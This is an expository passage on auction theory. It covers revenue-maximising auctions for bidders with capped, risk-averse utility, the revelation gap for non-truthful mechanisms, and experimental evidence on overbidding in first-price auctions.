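A bidder's utility rises one for one with money up to the cap C and is flat beyond it. A bidder with C = 2 is risk neutral over gains from 0 to 2, but a gain of 5 is worth no more to her than a gain of 2. A bidder with a small cap is strongly risk averse, and one with an infinite cap is risk neutral. Losers neither pay nor receive anything, and a winner pays at most her value.

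Fu and colleagues chose this family because it keeps the incentive constraints linear. They call it unrealistic, but point out that all concave functions can be built from capped ones. For a gain x, for example, 1 − e^(−x) is the average of min(x, C) when C has density e^(−C). The results do not automatically carry over to such averages, because an auction designed for one cap can give a bidder with another cap a reason to lie.

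### Why two prices are enough

A seller could offer each type any lottery over prices, but Fu and colleagues prove that when utility is capped at C, she needs only two prices for type v, namely v and v − C.

In any truthful auction that sometimes leaves type v with a gain above C, the seller can raise the price in those cases to v − C. Type v's utility stays at C, and any other type that reports v now pays more, so no lie becomes more attractive.

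Every honest winner now gains between 0 and C. Suppose type v wins at price v − w, for a gain of w. The seller can replace this price with a lottery that charges v − C with probability w/C and v otherwise. The average price is still v − w, and type v's expected utility is still (w/C)·C = w. Another type who reports v faces a riskier price with the same average, so her expected utility does not rise, because u is concave.

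For example, let C = 2 and suppose that a bidder with value 3 pays 2 when she wins. The seller replaces this price with 1 or 3, with equal probability. A bidder with value 4 who reports 3 used to gain 2 for certain. She now gains 3 or 1, but a gain of 3 gives her a utility of only 2, so her expected utility falls to 1.5.

Maskin and Riley found that fixed payments are best when the marginal utility of money is convex. Here marginal utility drops from 1 to 0 at the cap, so it is not convex, and random prices help. The discount brings a winner who reports her value truthfully exactly to her cap, so a higher type who imitates her gets no utility from the extra gain.

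### The incentive condition

Let q(v) be the probability that type v wins and pays her full value, and d(v) the probability that she wins at the discounted price. Her total chance of winning is Q(v) = q(v) + d(v). An honest bidder gains nothing at the full price and C at the discounted price, so her expected utility is C·d(v).

Compare v with a higher value v⁺ that is at most C above it. If type v⁺ reports v, she gains v⁺ − v at the full price. At the discounted price she gains more than C, which is worth C. She therefore tells the truth if

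C·d(v⁺) ≥ C·d(v) + (v⁺ − v)·q(v).

If type v reports v⁺, she loses v⁺ − v at the full price and gains C − (v⁺ − v) at the discounted price. Truth is at least as good if

C·d(v) ≥ C·d(v⁺) − (v⁺ − v)·Q(v⁺).

Together, the two conditions give

q(v)/C ≤ [d(v⁺) − d(v)]/(v⁺ − v) ≤ Q(v⁺)/C.

Since U = C·d, the rent must grow at a rate between q(v) and Q(v). For a risk-neutral bidder, it grows at exactly Q(v). The rate is not fixed for a capped bidder because, when she wins at the discounted price, she is at the kink in her utility function, where gaining a unit of money adds no utility but losing one lowers her utility by one unit. The seller prefers the slowest rate, q(v).

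### The linear program

When only finitely many values are possible, the seller chooses q(v) and d(v) for each of them to maximise

Σ f(v)·[v·q(v) + (v − C)·d(v)],

where f(v) is the probability of value v. The probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to at most 1, and the incentive condition must hold for every pair of values up to C apart. If v⁺ is more than C above v, type v⁺ would gain at least C at either of type v's prices, so d(v⁺) must be at least Q(v). With k possible values, the program has 2k unknowns and a number of constraints that grows with k².

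Expected utility is always linear in the probabilities of outcomes, but with a general concave utility, any number of payments may matter. Bhalgat and colleagues describe an auction by giving every possible payment two probabilities, one that the bidder pays it and gets the object and one that the bidder pays it and does not. Capped utility reduces this list to two numbers per type.

Suppose C = 0.5 for the earlier buyer, who values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The incentive constraint is d(2) ≥ Q(1), and a discount for the low type only reduces revenue, so d(1) = 0. Revenue is then 1 + q(1)/4, which is largest at q(1) = 1. The seller always delivers the object and charges the low type 1 and the high type 1.5, for revenue of 1.25. A risk-neutral high type would claim to be the low type and save 0.5, and a seller facing a risk-neutral buyer could earn at most 1.

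With several bidders, the winning probabilities must also be achievable with only one object for sale. When bidders differ, Kim Border's general test for this imposes a condition on every set of types, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of types. *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction* (Alaei, Fu and colleagues, 2012) replaces the test with a game of passing a token. The seller starts with the token and goes through the bidders in order. Each bidder takes it from the current holder with a probability that depends on both their types. Whoever has it at the end gets the object, and if the seller still has it, the object goes unsold. Every feasible set of winning probabilities can come from such a game, and linear equations describe the game. Fu and colleagues use this to compute the best auction for bidders with different caps and distributions,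 with a linear program whose size grows with the square of the total number of types.

### A higher value can mean a lower chance of winning

For risk-neutral bidders, Q can never fall as v rises. Fu and colleagues give an example with one bidder, two possible values and C = 2 in which it does:

| Value | Chance of winning at the discounted price | Chance of winning at the full price | Total chance of winning | Utility if honest | Utility from the other report |
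|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 (pays 1) | 1/3 (pays 3) | 5/6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 (pays 2) | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

If the bidder with value 4 reported 3, she would win more often and pay 1.80 on average after a win instead of 2. She would still gain nothing by lying, because only 2 of her surplus of 3 would count when the price is 1. Her expected utility would be ½·2 + ⅓·1 = 4/3. A risk-neutral bidder would count the whole surplus and gain by reporting 3.

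The example requires a random price. If each type pays a non-random amount after a win and nothing after a loss, Q cannot fall, as Fu and colleagues also prove.

### Revenue far above the risk-neutral maximum

The equal-revenue distribution shows how much a seller can gain from capped utility. A buyer's value lies between 1 and h and is at least p with probability 1/p for every p in that range, so it equals h with probability 1/h. Every price p from 1 to h therefore earns expected revenue p·(1/p) = 1, and a seller can expect to earn no more than 1 from a risk-neutral buyer.

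Now let C = 1. The seller always delivers the object and charges v − 1. An honest buyer keeps 1, which is her cap. Understating her value would lower her payment without raising her utility, and overstating it would leave her with less than 1. The average value is 1 + ln h, so revenue is ln h. With h = 1000, the seller earns 6.9 instead of 1, and the ratio grows without limit as h rises.

The seller must know the cap for this to work. A risk-neutral buyer would report 1 and get the object for free.

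The example also needs a distribution in which very high values are fairly common. Feng, Hartline and Li (2020), in *Selling to Non-linear Agents*, study distributions whose hazard rate f/(1 − F) never falls, such as the uniform and the exponential. They show that the best single price then earns at least 1/e, or 37%, of what any mechanism could earn from one buyer with strictly increasing concave utility, including mechanisms that charge her when she does not get the object. A risk-averse buyer takes part only if her average gain is at least zero, so no mechanism can collect more than her average value, and for these distributions the best price earns at least 1/e of that average. The result does not cover the equal-revenue distribution, whose hazard rate, 1/v, falls as v rises.

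### Extra revenue when no value exceeds the cap

One might expect a cap to be irrelevant if no bidder's value exceeds it. Fu and colleagues show otherwise with the equal-revenue distribution and h = C = 1000. The chance of the discounted price rises steadily with the value, d(v) = 0.0006·(v − 1). The chance of paying the full value is 0.6, or whatever is left once the two would add up to more than 1. Four types fare as follows:

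| Value | Chance of paying v | Chance of paying v − 1000 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.059 | 6.54 |
| 500 | 0.600 | 0.299 | 150.30 |
| 1000 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 400.60 |

The incentive condition holds because d rises by 0.0006 per unit of value, while q(v)/C is never above 0.0006 and Q(v)/C is never below it. Revenue is about 1.56, compared with 1 from a risk-neutral buyer. The highest type keeps a rent of 599, while a risk-neutral buyer with the same chances of winning would need a rent of 866.

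For every type below 1000, the discounted price is negative. A buyer with value 500 who gets the discount receives the object and 500 in cash. A buyer with value 600 who imitated her would end up with 1100, and the last 100 would be worthless to her. If the seller could not pay winners, no buyer could gain more than her value, which is at most the cap. The buyer would then act as if risk neutral, and the seller could earn no more than 1.

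### A three-part bound on revenue

Type v's average payment is vQ(v) − C·d(v), as if she paid her full value after every win and received a rebate of C with probability d(v). By the left half of the incentive condition, the average rebate C·d(v) is at least the integral of q from 0 to v. Since q = Q − d,

p(v) ≤ vQ(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(z) dz + ∫₀ᵛ d(z) dz.

The first two terms are Myerson's payment formula, so their average over all types is the average of φ(v)Q(v), where φ is the virtual value. The last integral is the most the cap can add, and Fu and colleagues bound it separately below and above C.

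For v above C, the integral of d from C to v is at most (v − C)·d(v), because the probability d never falls as v rises.

Below C, the proof replaces d with the lowest curve that satisfies the left half of the incentive condition. This cannot lower payments, because the discounted price v − C is not positive there. The new curve may break other incentive constraints, but that does not matter for an upper bound. Since the new d starts at zero and its slope never falls, its integral from 0 to v is at most half of v·d(v). The integral is therefore at most v·d(v) minus itself, which is what a risk-neutral bidder would pay if her chance of winning were d(v). On average, this payment equals φ(v)·d(v).

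Let φ⁺ and (v − C)⁺ stand for φ and v − C with negative values set to zero. A bidder's average payment is then at most

E[φ⁺(v)·Q(v)] + E[φ⁺(v)·d(v)] + E[(v − C)⁺·d(v)].

In the example with C = 1000, the virtual value is zero for every type except the highest, for which it is 1000. The three parts of the bound are 1, 0.599 and 0, which sum to 1.599, close to the actual revenue of 1.558. Without the middle part, the bound would be 1, which is below the actual revenue.

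### Two simple auctions and a third of the optimum

Suppose all bidders have the same cap and their value distributions are regular. Summed over the bidders, each of the two parts with φ⁺ is at most R, the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction for risk-neutral bidders. If the distributions are also identical, that auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, which earns R from capped bidders too because risk attitudes do not affect their bids.

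The remaining part is at most the average of the highest value minus C, counted as zero when negative. A modified second-price auction, which Fu and colleagues call the capacitated second-price auction, earns at least this much. The highest bidder wins and pays the larger of the second-highest bid and her own bid minus C. With C = 1 and bids of 3 and 0.5, she pays 2. She still bids her value, because the higher price takes only the part of her gain above C, which is worth nothing to her.

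If the modified auction earns S, no auction allowed in the model earns more than 2R + S. That is at most three times the larger of R and S, so the better of the two auctions earns at least a third of the maximum revenue. The modified auction collects almost the whole value of the object when the cap is very small, but when the cap is very large its price rule rarely makes a difference and the reserve price matters more.

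Between these extremes, the better of the two simple auctions can fall well short of the maximum. With one buyer, the equal-revenue distribution, h = 1000 and C = 368, a posted price earns 1, and so does charging v − 368, or nothing to buyers with values below 368. A two-priced rule earns about 2.30 if d(v) rises by 0.74/368 per unit of value until it reaches 1 and q(v) is the smaller of 0.74 and 1 − d(v). This rule satisfies the incentive condition, so each simple auction earns at most 44% of the maximum.

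The modified auction matters when the cap is small relative to the highest value. Feng, Hartline and Li (2019), in *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing*, use the three-part bound to show that for one buyer with a regular distribution, a single posted price is within a factor of 2 + ln(h/C) of the maximum, where h is the highest value and C is at most h. The logarithm is unavoidable. If the buyer's value v follows the equal-revenue distribution, charging v − C when v is above C, and nothing otherwise, earns ln(h/C) in expectation.

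These bounds depend on the rule that a winner never pays more than her value. Feng, Hartline and Li drop this rule in an example with the equal-revenue distribution and C = h. The seller always delivers the object and charges either v − h or h, with equal chance. With h = 1000, a buyer with value 10 gets the object and either receives 990 or pays 1000. Her average gain is 5, so she takes part, and reporting a lower value would only bring her more cash when her utility is already at its cap. Revenue is half the average value, or 3.95, compared with at most 2 under the rule.

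Fu and colleagues also extend the guarantee of a third to bidders with different caps and different regular distributions, using two auctions in which each type pays a fixed price if it wins. One gives the object to the winner of Myerson's auction, and the other gives it to the bidder with the highest v − C, if that is positive. For each allocation, they construct prices under which bidders report their values honestly and each type pays, on average, at least Myerson's payment and at least (v − C)·Q(v). The seller runs whichever auction earns more. This guarantees a third of the maximum revenue without random prices, though reaching the maximum requires them.

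The seller must know the distribution of values to choose between the two auctions, and she must also know the cap to run the modified one. With at least two identical bidders, a first-price auction guarantees her a fixed share of the maximum revenue even if she knows neither.

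## When the seller does not know the value distribution or the risk attitudes

A seller who replaces a first-price auction with a direct mechanism has to know the bidders' utility function and the distribution of their values, because she works out their bids for them. Suppose two bidders have utility u(x) = x^r and values on [0, 1] with F(v) = v^k. The bid equation then gives b(v) = kv/(k + r):

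| Distribution | Utility | Equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|
| F(v) = v | x | 0.50v |
| F(v) = v | √x | 0.67v |
| F(v) = v² | x | 0.67v |
| F(v) = v² | √x | 0.80v |

A seller who does not know k and r cannot tell which fraction of a report to enter as a bid.

Fu and colleagues therefore do not apply the revelation principle when they look for an auction that works without this knowledge. A direct mechanism for such a seller must make truthful reporting an equilibrium under every distribution she considers possible. Hartline (2026) explains in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* how demanding this is. If the possible distributions include all those under which each rival's value is certain, truthful reporting must be optimal against every particular set of rivals' values, not just on average. Bayesian incentive compatibility then becomes dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, and a deterministic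 auction can only offer each bidder a price that depends on her rivals' reports, as the second-price auction does.

### A fifth of the maximum revenue

Fu and colleagues prove that the first-price auction earns at least a fifth of the maximum revenue with two or more bidders who all have the same capped utility and draw their values independently from the same regular distribution. The maximum is over all auctions in which losers neither pay nor receive anything and winners pay at most their values. It assumes a seller who knows the distribution and the cap C, but a seller can run the first-price auction without knowing either.

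The proof starts from the three-part bound on revenue. Let R be the most a seller could earn from risk-neutral bidders with the same values, and let T be the average amount by which the highest value exceeds C, counted as zero when it does not. No auction in the model earns more than 2R + T.

The first-price auction earns at least T because no winner keeps more than C. A bidder who would keep more than C could raise her bid slightly and win more often without losing utility. The first-price auction also earns at least as much as the second-price auction, since risk aversion never lowers first-price bids.

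Bulow and Klemperer proved that a second-price auction without a reserve price earns at least as much from n risk-neutral bidders as the best auction earns from n − 1, if their values come from the same regular distribution. A seller with n − 1 bidders could run the auction that would earn R from n real bidders and invent the missing one. She would lose only the invented bidder's payments, which average 1/n of R. The second-price auction therefore earns at least (n − 1)/n of R, or at least half of R with two bidders.

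Maximum revenue is thus at most T plus four times the second-price revenue, and so at most five times the first-price revenue. With n bidders, the factor of five becomes 2n/(n − 1) + 1, which is 4 for three bidders, 3.2 for ten, and approaches 3 as n grows.

Where the argument above uses T, Fu and colleagues use the modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays at least her bid minus C. They state that the first-price auction always earns at least as much as this auction, which is not quite right. With two uniform bidders and C = 0.6, no bidder's gain in the first-price auction reaches the cap, so it earns 0.333, while the modified auction earns 0.355. The theorem still holds because the proof requires only the weaker comparison with T.

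The first-price auction often earns much more than its worst-case guarantee of one fifth. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], it earns at least 1/3 whatever the cap, and no auction in the model can earn more than the average highest value of 2/3. With two bidders whose values follow the equal-revenue distribution on [1, 1000] and C = 1, the average highest value is 13.8. The first-price auction earns at least 12.8, because the winner's profit is at most 1, while the second-price auction earns 2.0.

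The guarantee needs competition. A single bidder in a first-price auction without a reserve would bid zero.

Fu and colleagues extend the result to position auctions, which assign bidders to slots with different chances of service, such as advertising slots on a search page. The seller rejects the lower half of the bidders and charges the others their bids when they get served. The first-price auction is nearly optimal for many families of utility functions when bidders are either almost risk neutral or extremely risk averse, but Fu and colleagues leave the cases in between open. They also leave open whether the first-price auction earns a fixed share of what a seller could earn by charging losers.

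### What truthful mechanisms lose

In the equal-revenue example, a seller who does not know the cap also loses revenue by asking bidders for their values. Her mechanism must be truthful for every possible cap, including one so large that the bidders are in effect risk neutral. Payments depend only on the reports, so she collects the same amount from capped bidders as from risk-neutral ones, which is at most R. In the example R is 2.0, while the first-price auction earns at least 12.8. As the highest possible value grows, the share of the maximum revenue that a truthful mechanism can earn falls towards zero.

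A seller who knows the cap but not the distribution can run the modified second-price auction, which is truthful for bidders with that cap. It earns at least as much as the ordinary second-price auction, so the same proof shows that it earns at least a fifth of the maximum.

Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, call the loss from insisting on truthful mechanisms the revelation gap. A mechanism's guarantee is the smallest share of the best possible result that it achieves under any distribution in a given class. Hartline defines the gap as the fraction of the best guarantee that a designer loses by considering only truthful mechanisms. For capped bidders with an unknown cap, the gap is one, which means that truthful mechanisms guarantee nothing while some other mechanism guarantees something.

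Researchers have measured the gap mainly for bidders whose utility is linear in money. Feng and Hartline study bidders who all have the same budget and a seller who wants the object to go to someone with a high value. If the distribution function is concave, the best mechanism is an all-pay auction, which the seller can run without knowing the distribution.

Suppose two bidders each have a budget of 1 and values uniform on [0, 5.5]. In the equilibrium of an all-pay auction, a bidder with value v bids her whole budget if v is above 2 and bids v²/11 otherwise. If low values were more common, with F(v) = √(v/5.5), the threshold would be about 2.6. The bidders work out the threshold themselves, whereas a truthful mechanism would need it written into its rules. In the uniform case, no mechanism that is truthful whatever the rival reports achieves more than 99% of the all-pay auction's result.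 The gap is therefore at least 0.01. It is at most 0.63, because a truthful ascending auction guarantees a share of 1/e.

Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, find a larger gap for revenue. Their seller faces one buyer and has one sample from the distribution of the buyer's value. The buyer knows the distribution but not the sample. A truthful mechanism amounts to using the sample to set a price. In their alternative, the buyer bids b and gets the object if b exceeds the sample. Whether or not she gets it, she pays a fixed fraction of the smaller of b and the sample.

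For regular distributions, this mechanism guarantees 54% of the maximum revenue, while no truthful mechanism guarantees more than 51%. If the hazard rate never falls, this mechanism guarantees 77%, and no truthful mechanism guarantees more than 65%.

In the second case, the mechanism works like an offer to sell at 0.824 times the sample, which the buyer must accept or refuse before she sees the sample. A risk-neutral buyer accepts if her value is at least 0.824 times the average value. With uniform values on [0, 1], she buys when v is at least 0.412, and the seller earns 0.242 on average. A seller who knew the distribution would earn 0.25, and one who posted the sample as the price would earn 0.167.

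Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Pricing with an Informed Buyer*, improve on this by letting the payment also depend on a report from the buyer. Under one of their rules, the buyer reports a number x and pays x plus a multiple of any amount by which the sample exceeds x. She uses her knowledge of the distribution to choose an x that lowers her average payment, and the seller benefits from that knowledge. The best rule of this kind guarantees between 79.1% and 79.6% of the maximum when the hazard rate never falls.

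The gap can be total even when the people are risk-neutral. In Hartline's example, a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c decide whether to trade. If a coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they achieve at least half of the best possible gains from trade.

Suppose a truthful mechanism guaranteed trade with probability at least ρ > 0 whenever v exceeds c, and consider a pair of values at which the probability is exactly ρ. The buyer could report a value just above c and gain almost ρ(v − c), so she must gain at least that much by reporting truthfully. The same holds for the seller. Together they would gain at least 2ρ(v − c), but their trade creates only ρ(v − c), and nobody else pays the difference.

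Hartline reports these guarantees, as shares of the best result for a designer who knows the distribution:

| Setting | Best truthful guarantee | Best guarantee of any mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation among bidders with equal budgets | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| One buyer, one sample, hazard rate never falls | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| Trade between one buyer and one seller | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |

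The 79.1% that Tang and colleagues guarantee raises the lower end of the gap in the middle row to 0.18.

Risk aversion weakens mechanisms that rely on an uncertain price. Suppose the buyer's value and a sample are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and the buyer must decide whether to buy at 0.824 times the sample before seeing it. A buyer with utility u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) buys only if her value is at least 0.440, and the seller's expected revenue is 0.231, compared with 0.242 from a risk-neutral buyer. The seller benefits from the buyer's knowledge of the distribution, but only by making the buyer bear the price risk.

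Bidders also need to know more when a mechanism is not truthful. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody needs to know the value distribution if a mechanism is truthful under every distribution. In a first-price auction, every bidder must know the distribution and her rivals' attitudes to risk.

### When the revelation principle holds in every environment

If bidders know the distribution, the seller could ask them for it and compare their answers. Hartline cites a mechanism built on this idea, by Caillaud and Robert, that earns an uninformed seller the maximum revenue from risk-neutral bidders. Feng and Hartline regard such schemes as fragile and impractical because they rely too literally on the assumption that everyone shares exactly the same beliefs.

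Whitmeyer considers a designer who knows the distribution of types, and proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that the players will play her favourite equilibrium. His proof builds a game in which a direct mechanism cannot avoid a bad equilibrium. Two players each have type 0 or 1, and the mechanism's outcome is their pair of reports. Each player wants to lie if the other lies and to be honest if the other is honest, and the designer prefers honesty.

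Adding a third message solves her problem. Whitmeyer chooses the payoffs so that the extra message is better than any lie, and honesty is better than the extra message once nobody lies. Honesty is then the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism cannot include the extra message because it allows only two reports, one for each type.

If the designer does not know the distribution, she must also assume that each player's beliefs about the others, given his own type, are the same under every distribution she considers possible. When at least two players have private information, this assumption holds only if she knows the distribution. When only one player has private information, it holds automatically, but she must then also judge each mechanism by the distribution under which it does best.

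When the designer does not know how likely each type is, a direct mechanism can do worse than an indirect one, as an example with two players shows. Player 2 has type 0 or 1 and always prefers outcome 0. Player 1 and the designer both want the outcome to match player 2's type. Player 1 has no private type, but he knows which of player 2's types is more likely. If the designer lets him choose the outcome, he picks the one that is more likely to match. In a direct mechanism, players report only their types, so the designer never learns what player 1 knows about the odds. The designer cannot use player 2's report either, because both of his types would report whatever leads to outcome 0.

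The principle returns if players report the distribution along with their types, though the designer must still assume her favourite equilibrium.

These theorems cover risk-averse bidders because Whitmeyer allows any expected utility over outcomes, and an outcome can include a payment. They concern all environments at once, so they do not imply that the principle fails in any particular auction.

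Whitmeyer also shows how a designer can avoid assuming that the players will play her favourite equilibrium. He takes a direct mechanism and adds side bets on the other players' reports to its payments. Each bet averages zero if the others are honest, whatever the player himself reports, so honesty stays optimal. If the others lie, some bets no longer average zero. He makes the bets large enough to eliminate every equilibrium except the honest one, and the designer's average payoff comes as close as she likes to the original.

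This repair assumes a known distribution, private values, independent types and payoffs that are additive in money, so it does not cover bidders whose utility is a concave function of net gain. For example, a bidder with u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) who keeps 0.2 for certain has a utility of 0.181. If she must also bet 1 on a fair coin toss, her expected utility falls to −0.263, so she would rather stay out and get 0.

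### Risk attitudes that only the bidder knows

If only the bidder knows how risk averse she is, the seller has to keep her from misreporting her utility function as well as her value.

In a small example, the seller can do this without any loss. Return to the single buyer who values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, in an auction where losers pay nothing. Whatever her value, suppose she is equally likely to be risk neutral or to have u(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The seller makes three offers:

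| Offer | Average gain for a risk-neutral buyer with value 2 | Expected utility for a risk-averse buyer with value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A 58.2% chance of the object, at a price of 1 if she gets it | 0.582 | 0.368 |
| The object for certain at 1.541 | 0.459 | 0.368 |
| The object for certain, free with probability 0.291 and otherwise at 2 | 0.582 | 0.252 |

A buyer with value 1 takes the 58.2% chance. A buyer with value 2 pays 1.541 if she is risk averse and accepts the random price if she is risk neutral. Where two offers are equally good, she takes the one the seller intends. Revenue is 1.031, the same average that a seller who could see the buyer's risk attitude would earn (1 from the risk-neutral buyer and 1.062 from the risk-averse one). The random price leaves the risk-neutral buyer the rent she requires without attracting the risk-averse one.

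Without the third offer, a risk-neutral buyer with value 2 would take the 58.2% chance, and revenue would be 0.822. The seller would earn more by ignoring risk aversion and posting a price of 1.

The offers depend on the seller knowing exactly which risk attitudes are possible. If the risk-averse buyer's coefficient of absolute risk aversion were 0.5 instead of 1, she too would take the 58.2% chance at value 2 and pay 0.582 on average instead of 1.541.

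Bhalgat and colleagues conclude that nobody can check whether a mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible without knowing the bidders' utility functions. This problem does not arise for a mechanism in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy whatever the mechanism's random choices, or for the insured payments of Dughmi and Peres if u is concave.

Both approaches limit the seller to what she could earn from risk-neutral bidders. With two bidders, uniform values and square-root utility, she would earn more from a first-price auction, even without a reserve. That auction would earn her 0.444, and the best reserve would add only 0.012. She would need to know u and F only to set that reserve.

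Chawla and colleagues look for a single menu that earns a fixed share of the maximum revenue however the buyer distorts probabilities. This is hard because, for some value distributions on [1, H], that maximum varies by a factor proportional to log H as the buyer's risk attitude changes. A good menu must therefore earn more from more risk-averse buyers. They show that menus of simple lotteries do so under an assumption about how risk aversion increases.

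### Approximately best mechanisms when utility functions are known

A seller who knows the utility functions and the distributions can guarantee more than a fifth. Bhalgat and colleagues guarantee a risk-neutral seller with one object 63% of the maximum expected revenue, where the maximum includes auctions that charge losers. With k identical objects, the guaranteed share is 1 − kᵏ/(k!eᵏ), which is 73% for two objects.

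Truthful reporting is optimal in their mechanism whatever the rivals report, so the bidders need not agree about each other's values. If the seller is risk averse and wants a mechanism that is truthful for any buyer utility function, Bhalgat and colleagues offer each buyer a fixed price in turn, from the highest price to the lowest, until the objects run out. This achieves at least close to 63% of the seller's maximum expected utility among dominant-strategy mechanisms. The seller must know her own utility function but not the buyers'.

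That maximum can be far below what a Bayesian mechanism achieves. Suppose a seller with two objects faces two buyers, each of whom values an object at 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise at 0. The seller's utility equals her revenue up to 0.1 and stays at 0.1 beyond that. The best dominant-strategy mechanism offers each buyer an object at a price of 1. The seller makes at least one sale with probability 0.19, so her expected utility is 0.019.

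If she knows that the first buyer is risk neutral, she can instead collect 0.1 from him every time, offer an object to the second buyer at a price of 1, and pass any payment from the second buyer on to the first. The first buyer never receives an object and only breaks even on average, so he would refuse the deal if he were even slightly risk averse. The seller always ends with 0.1, about five times her expected utility from posted prices, and this ratio grows without limit as high values become rarer and her cap shrinks with them.

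## Evidence on bidders' risk attitudes, and rival models

An auction that exploits risk aversion earns more only if bidders dislike risk in the way the seller assumes. Laboratory auctions offer the clearest test of this assumption because the experimenter chooses each bidder's value and can compare it with the bid. Participants usually bid more than risk-neutral bidders would, but economists disagree about whether risk aversion is the reason.

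### Bids above the risk-neutral level

In a typical experiment, a computer privately assigns each participant a random value, for example between $0 and $10. The highest bidder receives no real object, only her value minus her bid in cash. If values are uniformly distributed, a risk-neutral bidder facing three rivals should bid three quarters of her value.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1985), in *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory; Calibrating Controls for Risk Aversion*, report that participants in early experiments bid significantly more than the risk-neutral amount in groups of four or more, but not in groups of three. Bidders with concave utility should bid more than the risk-neutral amount, and if they all have the same utility function, they should also bid the same fraction of their values. But Cox and colleagues rejected identical bidding in 13 of 23 groups.

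One model gives each bidder her own exponent r in the utility function x^r. With uniform values, the first-price bid formula for x^r still holds with each bidder's own r, except at the highest values. A bidder with r = ½ bids 86% of her value against three rivals. *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1988) found that 47 experiments generally support this model, while the version with identical bidders fails.

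The model also predicts that tripling all cash payments leaves bids unchanged, since this only multiplies every utility by 3^r. Cox and colleagues tripled the payments and found no significant effect on bids. Contrary to the model, however, a minority of participants bid zero or their whole value when their value is low, apparently because so little is at stake.

### Attempts to change or remove risk aversion

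If risk aversion causes the high bids, changing how profits turn into cash should change them. The 1985 paper tried this in two ways.

In one experiment, winners received 0.02 times the square of their profit in cents. Squaring the profit doubles r, so a person with r = ½ should bid like a risk-neutral person and lower her bid on an $8 value from $6.86 to $6.00. Twelve people in groups of four played ordinary auctions and then 20 auctions with squared profits. Eight of them lowered their bids on average. But the squared payment is smaller than the ordinary one for potential profits below 50 cents and larger for those above. Participants tended to bid lower in the first case and higher in the second, as if they wanted to earn about what they had earned before.

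In the other experiment, the auction winner received one ticket for each cent of profit in a draw with 1,000 tickets. She got $7.50 if one of her tickets was drawn and 25 cents otherwise. Tickets change only the probability of the larger prize, and expected utility is linear in probabilities, so everyone should bid as if risk neutral, whatever the shape of u. When bidding for cash, ten of twelve new participants had bid significantly above the risk-neutral level. Only one of the ten switched to risk-neutral bidding when the reward was tickets.

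John Kagel and Alvin Roth took this as evidence against the risk-aversion explanation. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, replied that the problem may be the lottery procedure. It works only if people treat a lottery over lotteries like the equivalent single lottery, and other experiments suggest that they often do not. Neither interpretation helps a seller who wants to offer lotteries to risk-averse buyers, because her menu relies on the same assumption.

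### Flat payoffs and noisy choice

Glenn Harrison argued in 1989 that participants in auction experiments lose so little by overbidding that their bids are weak evidence of their preferences. Suppose four bidders have values uniform between $0 and $10, and three of them bid three quarters of their values. If the fourth is risk-neutral and has a value of $5, she should bid $3.75, for an average gain of 15.6 cents. Bidding $4.25 instead lowers her average gain by two cents. If her value is $9, bidding 50 cents too much lowers it by six cents.

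Cox and colleagues answered that these losses add up. In one series of their experiments, participants would have earned $48.42 on average by bidding as risk-neutral theory prescribes, but they earned $22.48. Harrison had also looked at median losses, which are small because a median bid rarely wins, whereas the original tests used winning bids.

Small losses could still produce overbidding if people make mistakes, and make those that lose little money more often than those that lose a lot. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey applied this idea, known as quantal response equilibrium, to auctions in 2002. But in the example above, a bidder with a value of $5 loses only 1.4 cents by bidding 50 cents too little, which is less than she would lose by bidding 50 cents too much. Such errors would therefore pull bids down slightly, unless the other bidders' errors changed what she should do.

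Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, multiplied payoffs by up to 20, so that a risk-neutral participant could earn as much as $250. Bids became significantly less erratic but did not move toward the risk-neutral level. If anything, they rose slightly. Noise therefore seems to explain much of the scatter in bids but not their high average.

### Pessimism, regret and the pleasure of winning

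A bidder may also bid high because she underestimates her chance of winning. Suppose she is risk neutral but treats a probability P as P^(1/r). She then maximises (v − b)·P^(1/r). The same bid maximises this expression raised to the power r, which is (v − b)^r·P. An expected-utility bidder with u(x) = x^r maximises exactly that. With r = ½, for example, a bidder who treats a 60% chance as 36% bids the same as one with square-root utility, so researchers cannot use first-price bids to distinguish the two explanations.

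Experimenters can, however, ask bidders about their chances of winning. *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities* reports that participants underestimated their probability of winning and overbid. After feedback on their predictions, they learned to predict correctly and then overbid significantly less. Risk aversion alone does not predict that response, although the paper's estimates still show differences in risk preferences.

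Regret is another possible explanation. A winner may regret paying more than she needed to, and a loser may regret missing a profitable purchase. *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret* explains how to separate this motive from risk aversion by changing the feedback bidders get after the auction. Stressing how much the winner overpaid should lower bids, and stressing what the loser missed should raise them. Neither kind of feedback changes the money at stake, so a bidder who cares only about money has no reason to respond.

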